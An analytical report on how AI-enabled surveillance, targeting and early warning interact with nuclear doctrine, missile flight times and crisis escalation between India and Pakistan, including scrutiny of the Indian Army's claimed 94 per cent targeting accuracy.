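# AI Targeting, Surveillance and Nuclear Escalation between India and Pakistan

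## India and Pakistan: nuclear forces, doctrines and recent crises

India and Pakistan are nuclear-armed neighbours in South Asia. They became separate countries in 1947, at the end of British rule, and have disputed Kashmir ever since. A military boundary, the Line of Control, divides the territory between them. They fought wars in 1947–48, 1965 and 1971, and each tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Most of their crises since the tests have begun with an attack by militants on Indian soldiers or civilians. India then blames groups based in Pakistan and has to decide whether and how hard to retaliate.

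The Indian and Pakistani armed forces are adding artificial intelligence (AI) to surveillance, targeting, air defence and drones. A missile from either country can reach the other's capital in minutes, leaving commanders little time to correct a human or software error. But much of what would shape a crisis predates AI: how many weapons each side has, who may fire them, what each government has threatened, and what both learned from earlier crises.

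AI in this setting covers several kinds of software. Classifiers sort images and signals, for example by marking a shape in a satellite picture as a missile launcher or matching a radar pulse to a type of radar. Sensor fusion combines data from radars, drones, satellites and intercepted signals into one picture. Drones carry software for navigation and for homing on a target, some of it so simple that engineers would disagree about whether it is AI. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can summarise reports and draft options for a commander.

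As far as outsiders can tell, little of this is close to the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) assume that AI in nuclear command systems mostly does support work such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and routine monitoring. They cite Saalman (2026), *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*. Their assumption concerns very secretive organisations and covers only nuclear command. AI is likelier to matter first in the radars, drones and missiles of conventional forces, which would fight the first days of any crisis.

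### Warheads and delivery systems

Neither government publishes the size of its arsenal. The usual figures come from SIPRI and from the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington. They agree closely, but the same small team produces both, so one set does not independently confirm the other.

Kristensen and Korda estimate that India had about 190 warheads in January 2026, slightly more than a year earlier, and that Pakistan had about 170, unchanged. They break the totals down as follows.

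| | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 48 warheads, for Jaguar and Mirage 2000 jets | 36 warheads, for Mirage III and V jets |
| Land-based missiles | 104 warheads, on missiles from the Prithvi-II (250–350 km) to the Agni-V (over 5,000 km) | 126 warheads, on missiles from the Nasr (70 km) to the Shaheen-II (2,000 km) |
| Sea-based missiles | 12 warheads, for the K-15 (700 km) | None in service; the Babur-3 cruise missile (450 km) is in development |
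| Warheads for missiles not yet in service | About 26 | About 8 |
| Total | About 190 | About 170 |

These numbers are more uncertain than they look. The Federation's estimate of September 2026, summarised in Telangana Today's *India’s nuclear arsenal estimated at 190 warheads* (2026), starts from India's stock of about 730 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium, give or take 170. At roughly four kilograms a warhead, that is enough for between 140 and 225 warheads. The gap is wider for Pakistan. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, calculate that Pakistan has material for more than 300 warheads, but estimate that it has about 170, largely because it lacks the launchers to carry more. The estimates depend to a large extent on counting launchers in satellite photographs.

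India's longer-range missiles are mainly meant for China, while Pakistan builds its arsenal against India alone and chooses its missiles' ranges accordingly. Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who advises Pakistan's nuclear command, has said that Pakistan chose the 2,750-kilometre range of the Shaheen-III, a missile still in development, so that it could reach the Andaman and Nicobar Islands, where India might otherwise base weapons beyond Pakistan's reach. The short-range Nasr can hit only troops on or near the battlefield. Many of the aircraft and missiles on both sides are dual-capable, meaning they can carry, or others believe they can carry, either a conventional or a nuclear warhead.

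India is well ahead of Pakistan at sea. Arms Control Association's *India Commissions Third Ballistic Missile Submarine* (2026) reports that the navy commissioned INS Aridhaman on 3 April 2026. The date comes from Indian press reports because the government has made no formal announcement beyond a cryptic social media post by the defence minister.

### Who gives the order, and where the warheads are

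India's cabinet set out the country's nuclear chain of command in a public statement in January 2003. Only the Political Council of the Nuclear Command Authority, which the prime minister chairs, may authorise nuclear use. An Executive Council under the national security adviser gives advice and passes on orders. The Strategic Forces Command, a military body, manages the weapons and would fire them.

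Pakistan's counterpart is the National Command Authority, which is also chaired by the prime minister and includes senior military officers and civilian officials. The Strategic Plans Division carries out the Authority's work. A former Division official quoted by Kristensen and colleagues says it runs operational planning, weapon development, storage and budgets, controls every movement of the nuclear forces, and implements the Authority's decisions on nuclear use. A constitutional amendment in November 2025 created the post of Commander of the National Strategic Command, held by an army officer whom the prime minister appoints on the army chief's recommendation.

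A civilian formally has the final say in both countries, but in Pakistan that authority may mean little in practice. Sood (2026) argues in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* that the Pakistani military can impose its will on elected officials and did so in 1999. Sood, a former Indian diplomat, is not a neutral source, but few dispute that the army has strong influence over Pakistani politics.

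How quickly Pakistan could carry out a launch order depends on how it stores its warheads, which it keeps away from the launchers. Samar Mubarakmand, a former head of the complex that builds its missiles, said in 2013 that each warhead was stored in three or four parts, each at a different site, and that crews would assemble it only at the last moment. If that still holds, it is one of the best safeguards in the region, because the hours of visible work needed to prepare a weapon would allow time to discover a false alarm. However, the statement is old and describes peacetime. Pakistan's military calls the Nasr missile a "quick response system", and a weapon meant to stop advancing troops is of little use unless crews assemble and move it early in a crisis.

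Analysts long assumed that India, too, stored warheads and launchers apart. Kristensen and Korda now think this is changing. India has begun to keep missiles in sealed canisters, which suit missiles with warheads already attached, and to send submarines on patrol. They estimate that India may have started to place about 12 warheads on a single submarine occasionally, though with "considerable uncertainty" about the figure. The Indian think tank CAPSS (2026) objects to the resulting alarm in the press. It argues that a missile submarine on patrol needs loaded tubes to deter anyone, and that reporters have confused normal operation with high alert. That is a fair point, but a loaded submarine still removes the delay that separate storage used to guarantee.

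### What each side threatens to do

India's 2003 statement commits it to no first use and massive retaliation. Under no first use, India will fire nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack on its territory or on its forces anywhere, though it reserved the right to use them in response to a major chemical or biological attack. Under massive retaliation, India promises that its response to any nuclear attack will be large enough to cause unacceptable damage. Sood explains that India does not distinguish between tactical nuclear weapons, for use on a battlefield, and strategic ones, for use against cities and bases.

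Indian ministers have since cast some doubt on no first use. In November 2016 the defence minister, Manohar Parrikar, publicly asked why India should bind itself to such a policy, and his ministry called the remark a personal opinion. In August 2019 Rajnath Singh, then defence minister, said that India had strictly followed the policy but that what happened in future would depend on circumstances. Neither remark changed the policy, and the government restated it to Parliament in 2026. But the pledge reassures Pakistan only if Pakistan believes it. A Pakistani planner who no longer believes it must prepare for a counterforce strike, an attack meant to destroy Pakistan's nuclear weapons before it can use them.

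"Pakistan does not have a No First Use policy," Kidwai said in May 2024. Its generals believe that India would win a long conventional war, and they want nuclear weapons to prevent one. They also prefer to keep the exact threshold for using those weapons vague, because they think an opponent who doesn't know the threshold will be more cautious.

Pakistan calls its posture full spectrum deterrence. Kidwai described this in 2023 as having weapons of every range, a wide choice of explosive yields, and the freedom to aim them at cities, India's nuclear forces or troops in the field. The battlefield option, which includes the Nasr missile, is a response to an Indian plan known as Cold Start. Pakistani officers came to believe that India meant to send eight or nine brigades, about 32,000 to 36,000 soldiers, across the border within two to four days, fast enough to seize territory before Pakistan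 or foreign governments could react and shallow enough to stay below the nuclear threshold.

Under the two doctrines, a single battlefield strike could escalate to the destruction of cities. If Pakistan fired one Nasr at an Indian armoured column on Pakistani soil, India's stated response would be a massive strike. Pakistan would still have enough warheads to destroy Indian cities, and Kidwai has threatened to do so, calling it "counter-massive retaliation". Each government is relying on a threat that would be ruinous to carry out. The United States has worried for years that Pakistan's short-range weapons make nuclear use more likely in a war with India, but Pakistani officials reject this.

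People in Pakistan disagree about whether full spectrum deterrence works. *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) treats it as a false promise, because the military told the public that nuclear weapons would prevent aggression at every level and they did not prevent the fighting of May 2025. The Pakistani brigadier Kazmi, in *Denying Space for War in South Asia* (2026), replies that the Nasr missile served its purpose by taking away India's confidence in a limited ground attack. He adds that Pakistan never called the missile a tactical nuclear weapon, but Kidwai spoke of "tactical nuclear weapons" in 2015 when he explained what the Nasr was for, and the foreign secretary used nearly the same words that year.

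Since Pakistan fielded the Nasr, India has sent commandos, then jets, then missiles and drones across the border, but no brigades. This is what one would expect if the Nasr had deterred large ground attacks but not air attacks, although India may never have been ready to carry out Cold Start. Either way, the fighting has moved towards weapons that depend on sensors and software.

### The ladder, the paradox and the accident

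Strategists describe the path from a border incident to nuclear war as an escalation ladder, with each rung more violent than the one below. Between India and Pakistan, the lower rungs might be a militant attack, a raid across the Line of Control and an air strike on a militant camp. Higher rungs include strikes on military bases and a ground invasion, followed by the use of a nuclear weapon on the battlefield and, at the top, nuclear attacks on cities. Real escalation is less orderly, because leaders can skip rungs and a strike that one side regards as modest may look to the other like the start of something much larger.

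According to what theorists call the stability-instability paradox, stability at the nuclear level permits instability at lower levels of conflict. If both sides are sure that neither will risk nuclear war, each may feel free to start smaller fights in the belief that they cannot escalate too far.

The Kargil conflict of 1999 is the standard example of the paradox. A year after the nuclear tests, Pakistani soldiers occupied heights of 14,000 to 16,000 feet on the Indian side of the Line of Control, overlooking the road that supplies Indian troops in Ladakh. In Sood's reading, Pakistan's generals were relying on their nuclear weapons to shield them from punishment. India fought uphill to retake the heights and used its air force, but ordered its pilots not to cross the line. Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* applies the same logic to India, which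 has since found more and more room for conventional strikes beneath the nuclear threshold. However, stability at the nuclear level depended on fear of escalation, and every crisis that ends safely gives both sides a reason to fear escalation less.

The paradox also assumes that leaders choose each step. Accidental escalation is a rise in violence that no leader chose, and it can begin in three ways.

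A technical fault is the simplest case. In August 2026 General Anil Chauhan, until recently India's top military officer, described a possible example from the May 2025 conflict. According to his account, reported in The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026), India had sent a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area and destroys itself by diving on a target, to look for radars near the Pakistani air base at Sargodha. It found none, came down, and may have hit the Kirana Hills, a site long associated with Pakistan's nuclear programme. Local videos suggest an explosion there, but the explanation is Chauhan's, and he offered it only as a possibility.

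The second route is an unauthorised act, in which an officer fires without orders or someone steals a weapon. Storing warheads in parts guards against this, but sending assembled short-range missiles to field units would remove much of that protection.

The third route is misreading, in which one side correctly detects an event but draws the wrong conclusion about what it means. A conventional missile in flight may look like a nuclear one, or a strike on an air base may look like an attempt to cut off the nuclear command. AI could affect all three routes, but it could help or harm most in misreading, because armies are buying it to interpret ambiguous data.

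### Crises since 2001

- 2001–02: Gunmen attacked the Indian parliament in December 2001. India moved its army to the border and kept it there for most of 2002, and Pakistan did the same. The Indian build-up took weeks, which gave Pakistan time to prepare and foreign diplomats time to intervene, and no war followed. Frustration with that slowness led to Cold Start.
- 2016: Militants killed 19 soldiers at an Indian army camp at Uri, in Kashmir. Indian commandos then crossed the Line of Control, and India announced that it had carried out "surgical strikes". Pakistan denied that any such strikes had taken place, which spared it from having to answer them.
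- 2019: A suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama, in Kashmir. Indian jets dropped bombs near Balakot, in undisputed Pakistani territory. Pakistan hit back from the air, shot down an Indian jet, captured the pilot and returned him within days. It also convened the National Command Authority, and a senior official told India, "I hope you know what the [National Command Authority] means".
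- 2022: In March India launched an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake, in peacetime. It crashed in Punjab province and killed nobody. Pakistan protested and did not retaliate.
- 2025: On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Kashmir. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it said militants used, and both sides then exchanged drones and missiles. By 10 May India was hitting air bases, some of which analysts believe have a nuclear role, and Pakistan was striking Indian bases in return. News agencies reported that Pakistan's prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, and his defence minister then said that no meeting had happened. A ceasefire took hold the same day.

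In each of the last three crises that followed a militant attack, India hit harder and deeper than before. Observers disagree about how close any of them came to nuclear use. Mike Pompeo, who was US secretary of state in 2019, later wrote that the two countries had come "close" to a nuclear conflagration that February. Sood thinks that Western officials exaggerate. He finds that leaders on both sides have been more restrained in nuclear words and deeds than their reputation suggests, and have contained escalation "rather adeptly". The political scientist Christopher Clary, whom Kristensen and colleagues quote, takes a middle view of the 2025 crisis. He saw less open nuclear signalling than in many earlier crises and did not think nuclear war was imminent, but he considers South Asia one of the most likely places for one. Sood's view is more convincing about past conduct. That record is weaker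 evidence about the next crisis, because half a dozen cases are too few to distinguish skill from luck, and the weapons were different each time.

### After May 2025

On the last day of the fighting, Indian officials told reporters that India would treat any future terrorist attack as an act of war. Two days later Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that India would not give in to "nuclear blackmail" and would no longer distinguish between terrorists and a government that supports them. If India applied this policy literally, the next crisis would begin at a much higher level of escalation. India's response would also depend heavily on quickly identifying who was behind an attack, using intelligence that is usually incomplete in the first days.

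India has not applied the declaration literally. In November 2025 a car explosion near the Red Fort in Delhi killed more than a dozen people. The cabinet called it a terrorist incident, but India did not strike Pakistan. The government evidently still decides case by case, which is reassuring but leaves Pakistan unsure which attacks would bring a response.

By early December 2026, there had been no further clash on the scale of May 2025. The most serious incident was a roughly two-hour exchange of fire in the Rajouri sector of the Line of Control in July 2026. Kunitsyna's *Exchange of Fire on the India-Pakistan Demarcation Line* (2026), written for the Russian outlet Vesti, reports that the Indian channel NDTV called it the first major breach of the ceasefire, after some smaller ones. Indian troops said they had stopped militants from crossing. On 16 November, soldiers in the Poonch district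 shot at what they took for infiltrators, according to Daily Pioneer's *Army fires around two dozen rounds after suspicious movement near LoC* (2026). Relations have not recovered. Outlook India's *What India’s Post Op-Sindoor Strategy Means For Pakistan* (2026) describes an Indian policy that stresses deterrence and leaves less room for talks.

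## How short flight times limit warning and decision

A leader under missile attack does not have the missile's whole flight time in which to decide on a response. Somebody first has to see the missile, make sure of what it is and pass the news up. Decision time is what remains:

decision time = flight time − detection − identification − reporting − execution

Detection runs from launch until a radar or satellite first picks up the missile. During identification, operators check that the signal is real and estimate where the missile will land. Reporting is the time the warning takes to reach someone with the authority to respond. Execution is the time crews need to carry out an order, which reduces the time left to decide only if the leader wants to act before impact.

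In *Night of Murder*, an essay on the 2019 crisis, Jeffrey Lewis estimates that a Pakistani Shaheen missile would reach New Delhi in about seven minutes. India's short-range Pralay would reach Islamabad in under six. An intercontinental missile takes about thirty minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A submarine could cut that to about ten by firing on a depressed trajectory, which is lower and flatter than usual.

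Even a thirty-minute missile flight leaves little time for a decision. In *Early Warning in South Asia*, Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003) describe American procedure as the analyst Bruce Blair reconstructed it from interviews with former warning officers. A satellite reported a launch after about half a minute. Officers spent about three minutes checking the report, which went up the chain to the president four to six minutes after launch. He then had about ten minutes for discussion, because the orders took two minutes to send and American missiles needed three minutes to launch and a few more to fly clear of their bases. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis estimates that the same half hour would give the president only two or three minutes at best.

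### Ballistic missiles

A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first minute or so and then coasts like a thrown stone, so school physics gives a fair estimate of its flight time. Assume flat ground, no air and a launch angle of 45 degrees, which gives the greatest range for a given speed. A missile with speed v then travels a distance R = v²/g and stays up for T = √2·v/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. Replacing v with √(gR) gives

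T ≈ √(2R/g)

For 700 kilometres, roughly the distance between the two capitals, T is about 378 seconds, or 6.3 minutes. The boost phase, while the engine burns, adds about a minute. Mian and colleagues add another minute for re-entry and estimate eight minutes from the Pakistani air base at Sargodha to New Delhi (581 kilometres), ten minutes from Agra to Karachi, and 13 minutes for a flight of 2,000 kilometres. Accounting for the Earth's curvature changes the flight time by only about ten seconds on the shortest routes.

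A ballistic missile's flight time varies roughly with the square root of the distance, so it falls more slowly than distance does. Sargodha is about 7% as far from New Delhi as the Soviet missile fields were from their American targets, but the flight takes about a quarter as long.

An attacker can shorten the flight time by firing a longer-range missile on a depressed trajectory. Mian and colleagues modelled a missile resembling Pakistan's Ghauri. Fired for maximum range, it flew 1,082 kilometres in 556 seconds and climbed to 250 kilometres. On a depressed trajectory, it flew 611 kilometres in 312 seconds and climbed no higher than 54 kilometres. They expect a warhead to survive the extra heating with slightly more shielding and a small loss of accuracy. Because these figures come from a calculation and not a flight test, five minutes is best read as a worst case.

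They then calculated when India would detect such a missile. India had acquired an Israeli missile-tracking radar, the Green Pine, by 2002, and they assumed one was at the Ambala air base, 437 kilometres from Sargodha. The radar would first detect the missile 87 seconds after launch, at a height of about 30 kilometres, because the curve of the Earth would hide it until then and a radar pointed too low picks up echoes from the ground. Operators would need about 20 more seconds to establish that the missile was heading for India. About 110 seconds would then have passed, leaving about 200.

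| | Soviet missile to the United States | Sargodha to New Delhi, depressed trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | About 30 minutes | About 5 minutes |
| Detection | About 30 seconds, by satellite | About 87 seconds, by radar |
| Identification | About 3 minutes | At least 20 seconds |
| Reporting | Warning goes to leaders 4 to 6 minutes after launch | Unknown |
| Execution | About 5 minutes, plus time for missiles to fly clear | Unknown; hours if crews must first assemble warheads |
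| Decision time | 2 to 10 minutes | About 3 minutes, less reporting and execution |

Warning satellites would not help much. An infrared satellite can spot a rocket's exhaust once it has risen above the clouds, but in South Asia this would give only 30 to 60 seconds more warning than radar. The United States and the Soviet Union gained several minutes from their satellites because missiles took much longer to come over their radars' horizon. The Week's *Seconds matter* (2026) gives the more hopeful view of Anirudh Sharma, who sees early detection as a way to control escalation, though he has a commercial interest in it as head of the Indian space-defence company Digantara. An extra minute would be useful for sirens, shelters and interceptors, but it would add very little time to consider a nuclear response.

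Short flight times would also leave little time to intercept a missile. Scientific American reports that India's defence research agency claims its planned missile shield would destroy an incoming missile three minutes after radar detects it. If radar detected the missile 87 seconds after launch, the shield would intercept it about four and a half minutes into a flight of little more than five.

### Low-flying cruise missiles

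A cruise missile flies like an aircraft and can stay low enough to hide behind the horizon. By Pythagoras, the horizon seen from a height h lies at a distance of about √(2rh), where r is the Earth's radius. Radar waves bend slightly downwards in the atmosphere. Engineers allow for this by using a radius one-third larger than the real one, as the electronic warfare handbook reproduced in RF Cafe's *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight* explains. Adding the radar's horizon to the missile's gives

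d ≈ 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is the greatest distance in kilometres at which the radar can see the missile, and h₁ and h₂ are their heights in metres. The table applies the formula to a missile flying 15 metres above the ground straight at the radar. Mach 2.8 is the lower end of the speed range for India's supersonic BrahMos, and Mach 0.8 is typical of Pakistan's subsonic cruise missiles.

| Radar | Missile comes into view at | Time to impact at Mach 2.8 | Time to impact at Mach 0.8 |
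|---|---|---|---|
| On a 20-metre mast | 34 km | 36 seconds | 2 minutes |
| On a tethered balloon at 3 km | 240 km | 4 minutes | 15 minutes |
| On an aircraft at 9 km | About 400 km | 7 minutes | 25 minutes |

A radar mast gives more warning if it stands in front of what it protects. At the border, it would give a city 100 kilometres behind it another 105 seconds of warning against the faster missile. A high-flying missile also comes into view from much farther away, about 470 kilometres for the same mast if the missile cruises at an altitude of 12 kilometres. Hills can shorten all these distances.

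Radar balloons and radar aircraft both have practical drawbacks. In 2015 an American radar balloon broke loose in bad weather and drifted hundreds of miles before it crashed. The accident discouraged further investment, according to *Extending the Horizon*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Radar aircraft are large, slow and easy to see. Chopra (2025), in *Are AEW&C Conceding Space to Satellites in View of Long-Range Missiles?*, argues that long-range air defences and air-to-air missiles, which both sides used in the May 2025 conflict, now force these aircraft to stay well back from the border. Each 100 kilometres they move back shortens their view into enemy territory by the same distance, which removes about 105 seconds of warning against a BrahMos missile.

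The horizon is only an upper limit on detection range. *Long-range Nuclear Cruise Missiles and Stability* (George Lewis and Postol, 1992) puts the frontal radar cross section of an American Tomahawk cruise missile, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar, at about 0.1 square metres. A small jet's is ten to twenty times larger. Detection range varies with the fourth root of the cross section, so a radar that can detect the jet up to 400 kilometres away could detect the missile up to roughly 200 kilometres away.

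They used such figures to dispute the common view that nuclear cruise missiles are stabilising because they are slow. A long flight gives the defender no extra time to respond if nobody detects the missile, and they warned that a small attack on the United States could go undetected until it arrived. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia*, a 2026 essay, is open to the same objection. It contrasts the BrahMos, which would reach Pakistan in two to five minutes, with Pakistan's subsonic missiles, which would take ten to fifteen minutes to reach India and so leave time for a hotline call. India would have that time only if it detected the missiles near the start of their flight. If it first detected them with a sensor on a mast beside the target, it would have two minutes.

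### What AI can speed up

A missile's flight time depends on its distance, speed and trajectory, and the horizon limits how early radar can detect it. On the depressed trajectory from Sargodha, the flight lasts about 300 seconds, and the radar has no data for software to process during the first 87. Against a low-flying cruise missile, moving the radar from a mast to an aircraft adds more than six minutes of warning, far more than faster processing could save.

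AI can shorten the time between a missile becoming visible and someone recognising it. A classifier may pick out a faint moving object from ground echoes that would hide it from an older system, recovering some of the detection range lost to a small radar cross section. Sensor fusion may match a radar track with a satellite report faster than two operators could by telephone. But most of the 20 seconds that Mian and colleagues allow for tracking is spent gathering measurements, and however good the software is, a trajectory estimated from five seconds of data is less certain than one estimated from 20.

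Automating the reporting of warnings could save more time, at least in principle. American officers spent three minutes on a warning, mostly asking other people whether their equipment was working and whether an attack made sense at that moment. An automated system could save that time by sending its assessment straight to the prime minister's office, but this would bypass the people whose job is to catch mistakes. The change would be worthwhile only if the system caught at least as many mistakes as they do.

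Execution is mostly physical work. Software can prepare target data and transmit an authenticated order in seconds, but it cannot assemble a warhead or drive a launcher out of its garage. If Pakistan's warheads were still in parts during a crisis, execution alone would take many times longer than an incoming missile's flight.

### Launch on warning

Under launch on warning, a country fires its missiles when its sensors indicate an attack, before the incoming warheads explode. A common argument is that short flight times will force India and Pakistan to adopt this policy, because a leader who waits may be killed, or may lose the weapons or the means of ordering their use.

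The United States was able to adopt launch under attack in 1979 because it had half an hour to respond to an incoming missile. American planners allowed five minutes for the launch sequence and 25 for everything else, according to the defence website War on the Rocks. India and Pakistan have far less time. Lewis considers it "extremely unlikely" that warning of a launch would reach either prime minister before the missile did. If India launched on a false report, it would break its no-first-use pledge and start a nuclear war.

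Mian and colleagues agree that nobody would have time to deliberate, but they draw the more worrying conclusion that any response to a warning would have to be "predetermined and automatic". A government could decide in advance to wait out the attack, which would make the warning useless to its leaders. Or it could decide to launch immediately, and Mian and colleagues suspect that a military organisation with an early warning system would lean towards this. The same three physicists therefore proposed in a newspaper article, *When early warning is no warning* (2004), that India and Pakistan agree not to install nuclear early warning systems.

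The proposal has a drawback, because the same radars guide interceptors and give people time to take shelter. Automatic launch requires missiles that are ready to fire, which neither country was thought to keep in peacetime when the proposal was written. The danger of automatic launch has become less remote as India appears to be moving away from storing warheads and missiles separately. AI would be an obvious tool for building an automatic response, but there is no public evidence that either government is using it for this.

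If warning will come too late, a leader has to make the important choices before any missile is in the air. One is whether to disperse launchers from their garrisons early in a crisis so that some survive an attack. Lewis expects pressure on the defender to disperse early and on the attacker to strike early, since an attack is more likely to succeed before the launchers leave. Dispersal takes hours, and the other side may see it and mistake it for preparation to fire.

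The other choice is to delegate, authorising officers in advance to retaliate if the leadership is dead or out of contact. Carnegie Endowment (2019) points out that even in the United States it would be very hard to get a valid order from a successor if the president died before acting. The problem would be worse in a capital seven minutes from the enemy's launchers. Delegation gives an enemy less reason to kill the leadership, but it also gives more people the power to use nuclear weapons, and some of them may be frightened or badly informed.

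The 2026 essay on missile compression argues, by contrast, that short decision times are destabilising in themselves. It subtracts 60 to 90 seconds for detecting and identifying a BrahMos, leaving a window of 30 seconds to three minutes, though by its own figures the upper end should be nearer four. It calls any window under two minutes "non-deliberative". A commander in that position cannot consult anyone or telephone the other side, and if he cannot tell what the missile carries, he may have to assume the worst. The essay treats the widely repeated figure of 30 to 45 seconds from the May 2025 conflict as a reported perception, not an established fact.

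The essay's two cases do not show leaders rushing. After the accidental BrahMos launch of 2022, Pakistan had perhaps two or three minutes before impact, by the essay's estimate, and responded afterwards with a protest. In 2025, too, leaders in effect waited out each attack and then decided, as one would expect from Lewis's argument. The essay is also unreliable on some details. It places the BrahMos crash site 250 to 300 kilometres inside Pakistan, whereas FAS's *Flying Under The Radar* puts it slightly more than 100 kilometres from the border.

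The argument is stronger for air defence crews, because they cannot wait. A battery commander with 36 seconds must decide in that time whether to fire, and will depend heavily on the software's recommendation.

Whole crises have become shorter as well. According to *How Technology Is Breaking Crisis Management In Nuclear South Asia*, a companion essay, diplomats had several days to work with in 2016, while in 2019 the main military actions took place within about 48 hours. This probably matters more for nuclear risk than the last minutes of a missile's flight, because governments decide over hours and days whether to disperse nuclear weapons and delegate authority over them. A government that expects the next crisis to move as fast as the last will be inclined to take both steps sooner. The essay acknowledges that speed and visibility can also help. In 2019, commercial satellite images let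 foreign governments check both sides' claims and direct their pressure accordingly.

### Other rivalries with short flights

In 1983 the United States began deploying Pershing II ballistic missiles in West Germany. By the method used above, they would have taken around 12 minutes to fly their full range of about 1,800 kilometres. Soviet leaders feared that these missiles could kill them before they ordered retaliation. In the same decade the Soviet Union built the "dead hand", a fallback system for transmitting launch orders automatically. The two governments eliminated the Pershings through a 1987 treaty, which restored decision time that better warning could not have restored.

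Seoul lies about 195 kilometres from Pyongyang. The formula gives a flight time of 3.3 minutes, or a little over four with the boost phase. South Korea has no nuclear weapons and plans to hit North Korean missiles before they launch. A 2022 North Korean law provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command. Both countries made these decisions in advance because neither expects to have time to make them later.

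India and China would have more time to react. A missile would take somewhat under 20 minutes to fly the nearly 3,800 kilometres between their capitals, and about 13 minutes to reach New Delhi from 2,000 kilometres away in western China. The companion essay therefore finds that time is shortened most between close neighbours with supersonic missiles, chiefly India and Pakistan and perhaps NATO and Russia around the Baltic. But India's rivalries with China and Pakistan are connected, because a single warning satellite in high orbit could watch both countries. It would gain India more time against China than against Pakistan, but Pakistan could not know which of them India had bought it for.

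## Turning sensor data into targets

Choosing where to aim a missile usually takes hours or days. This choice is part of what soldiers call the kill chain, the process that runs from first noticing a target to checking whether a strike destroyed it. Indian and Pakistani officers both credit their kill chains with successes in the May 2025 conflict. The Indian Army says AI was a large part of its kill chain.

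### From sensor to strike

Targeting begins with data from radars, drones, satellites and radio receivers, which produce far more than analysts can look through. Classifiers help by discarding empty images and sorting familiar signals from new ones, but software cannot recover what no sensor recorded. A launcher can move between two satellite passes, and a listening post cannot detect a unit that keeps its radios and radars off. *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor* (Ladwig, 2026) describes Pakistani drone flights seemingly intended to make Indian crews switch on their radars so that Pakistani receivers could locate them. The Indian crews used their radars for short periods.

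The next step is fusion. Two reports of a truck, ten minutes and five kilometres apart, may describe one truck or two. Software compares position, time, speed and type of signal, and estimates which is more likely. It can wrongly merge two trucks and lose a target, or split one truck in two and create a false target. Delay makes both errors more likely because targets move between reports. A truck at 40 kilometres an hour covers almost seven kilometres in ten minutes, and a jet at 900 kilometres an hour covers 15 kilometres in one minute. Fusion also fails when data formats are incompatible or databases are not connected.

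Analysts then look for places worth striking. Image classifiers help, though decoys and camouflage nets may fool them. Other models predict a unit's current location from its past movements, but they do badly when the unit does something new, as armies tend to do in a war.

An officer has to approve the target. Software can rank the candidates and gather the evidence for each, but the officer can check a recommendation only if the screen also shows the underlying image and its date. When the list grows faster than the staff, officers give each target less attention and find it harder to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

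During the strike itself, software helps plan routes and timing and account for wind. This makes a weapon more likely to land on its coordinates, but that doesn't help if the coordinates are wrong.

Damage assessment is the last step in targeting. Software can find a new hole in a hangar roof by comparing images from before and after a strike, but it can't tell whether an aircraft was inside. Ladwig reports that India used drones and satellite images for quick assessments in May 2025. Pakistan seems to have had more trouble. According to The Wire, General Chauhan, the former Indian military chief, said that Pakistan kept trying to obtain satellite images of its own strikes until about 12 May, two days after the ceasefire. Chauhan took this as a sign that the strikes had hit nothing, but a shortage of images would explain Pakistan's efforts equally well.

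Even the number of aircraft lost is still disputed. Pakistan claimed to have destroyed six Indian aircraft on the first night. Kadidal reports in *Six Pakistan aircraft destroyed during May conflict, says IAF air chief* that India's air chief made the same claim about six Pakistani aircraft three months later. Ladwig finds that images of wreckage support the claim that India lost at least two fighters. A government that does not know what its strike achieved may strike again to be sure. It may also claim success and stop, so poor damage assessment does not always escalate a crisis.

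### The Indian Army's 94 per cent

In October 2025, Lieutenant General Rajiv Sahni, who ran the Indian Army's information systems during the conflict, gave reporters the fullest official account of AI's role in it. Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025) reports that the army combined about 23 applications into one picture of operations, intelligence and logistics. AI fused the data, helped to assess threats and summarised the previous three hours' events. It also produced heat maps, which a joint control centre used to decide where to send resources. Sahni said that humans stayed in the loop throughout.

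The main application for finding targets collated electronic intelligence. ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India’s first AI-enabled operation* calls it ECAS, and Sahni said that engineers trained its model on 26 years of Indian data about Pakistani equipment. Every radar sends out pulses with a characteristic frequency, length and rhythm, which help identify its type. The Indian archive recorded these signatures, along with each piece of equipment's movements and unit. When a receiver picked up a signal in May 2025, the software could compare it with that history and with live feeds from drones, radars and satellites. A separate weather application forecast winds up to 200 kilometres inside enemy territory to help aim long-range weapons.

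Sahni said the system locates targets with "more than 94 per cent" accuracy, according to The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets*. He said the army could pinpoint where a particular gun or missile unit "would be located on the border". Rediff's report of the same briefing gives the accuracy as "over 90 per cent". Nobody appears to have published a test report showing which figure is right or what Sahni was counting.

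Accuracy is a fraction, and without the denominator the number could mean several different things.

| What 94% might be a share of | What it would show | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Places on the target list that really held the equipment | Few wasted shots | How much equipment the system missed |
| Pakistani equipment near the border that the system found | Little missed | How many empty places it also listed |
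| Intercepted signals that it matched to the right radar or radio | Good sorting of signals | Where the equipment was at that moment |
| Predicted positions that were close enough | Good forecasting | How close was "close enough": 50 metres or five kilometres |

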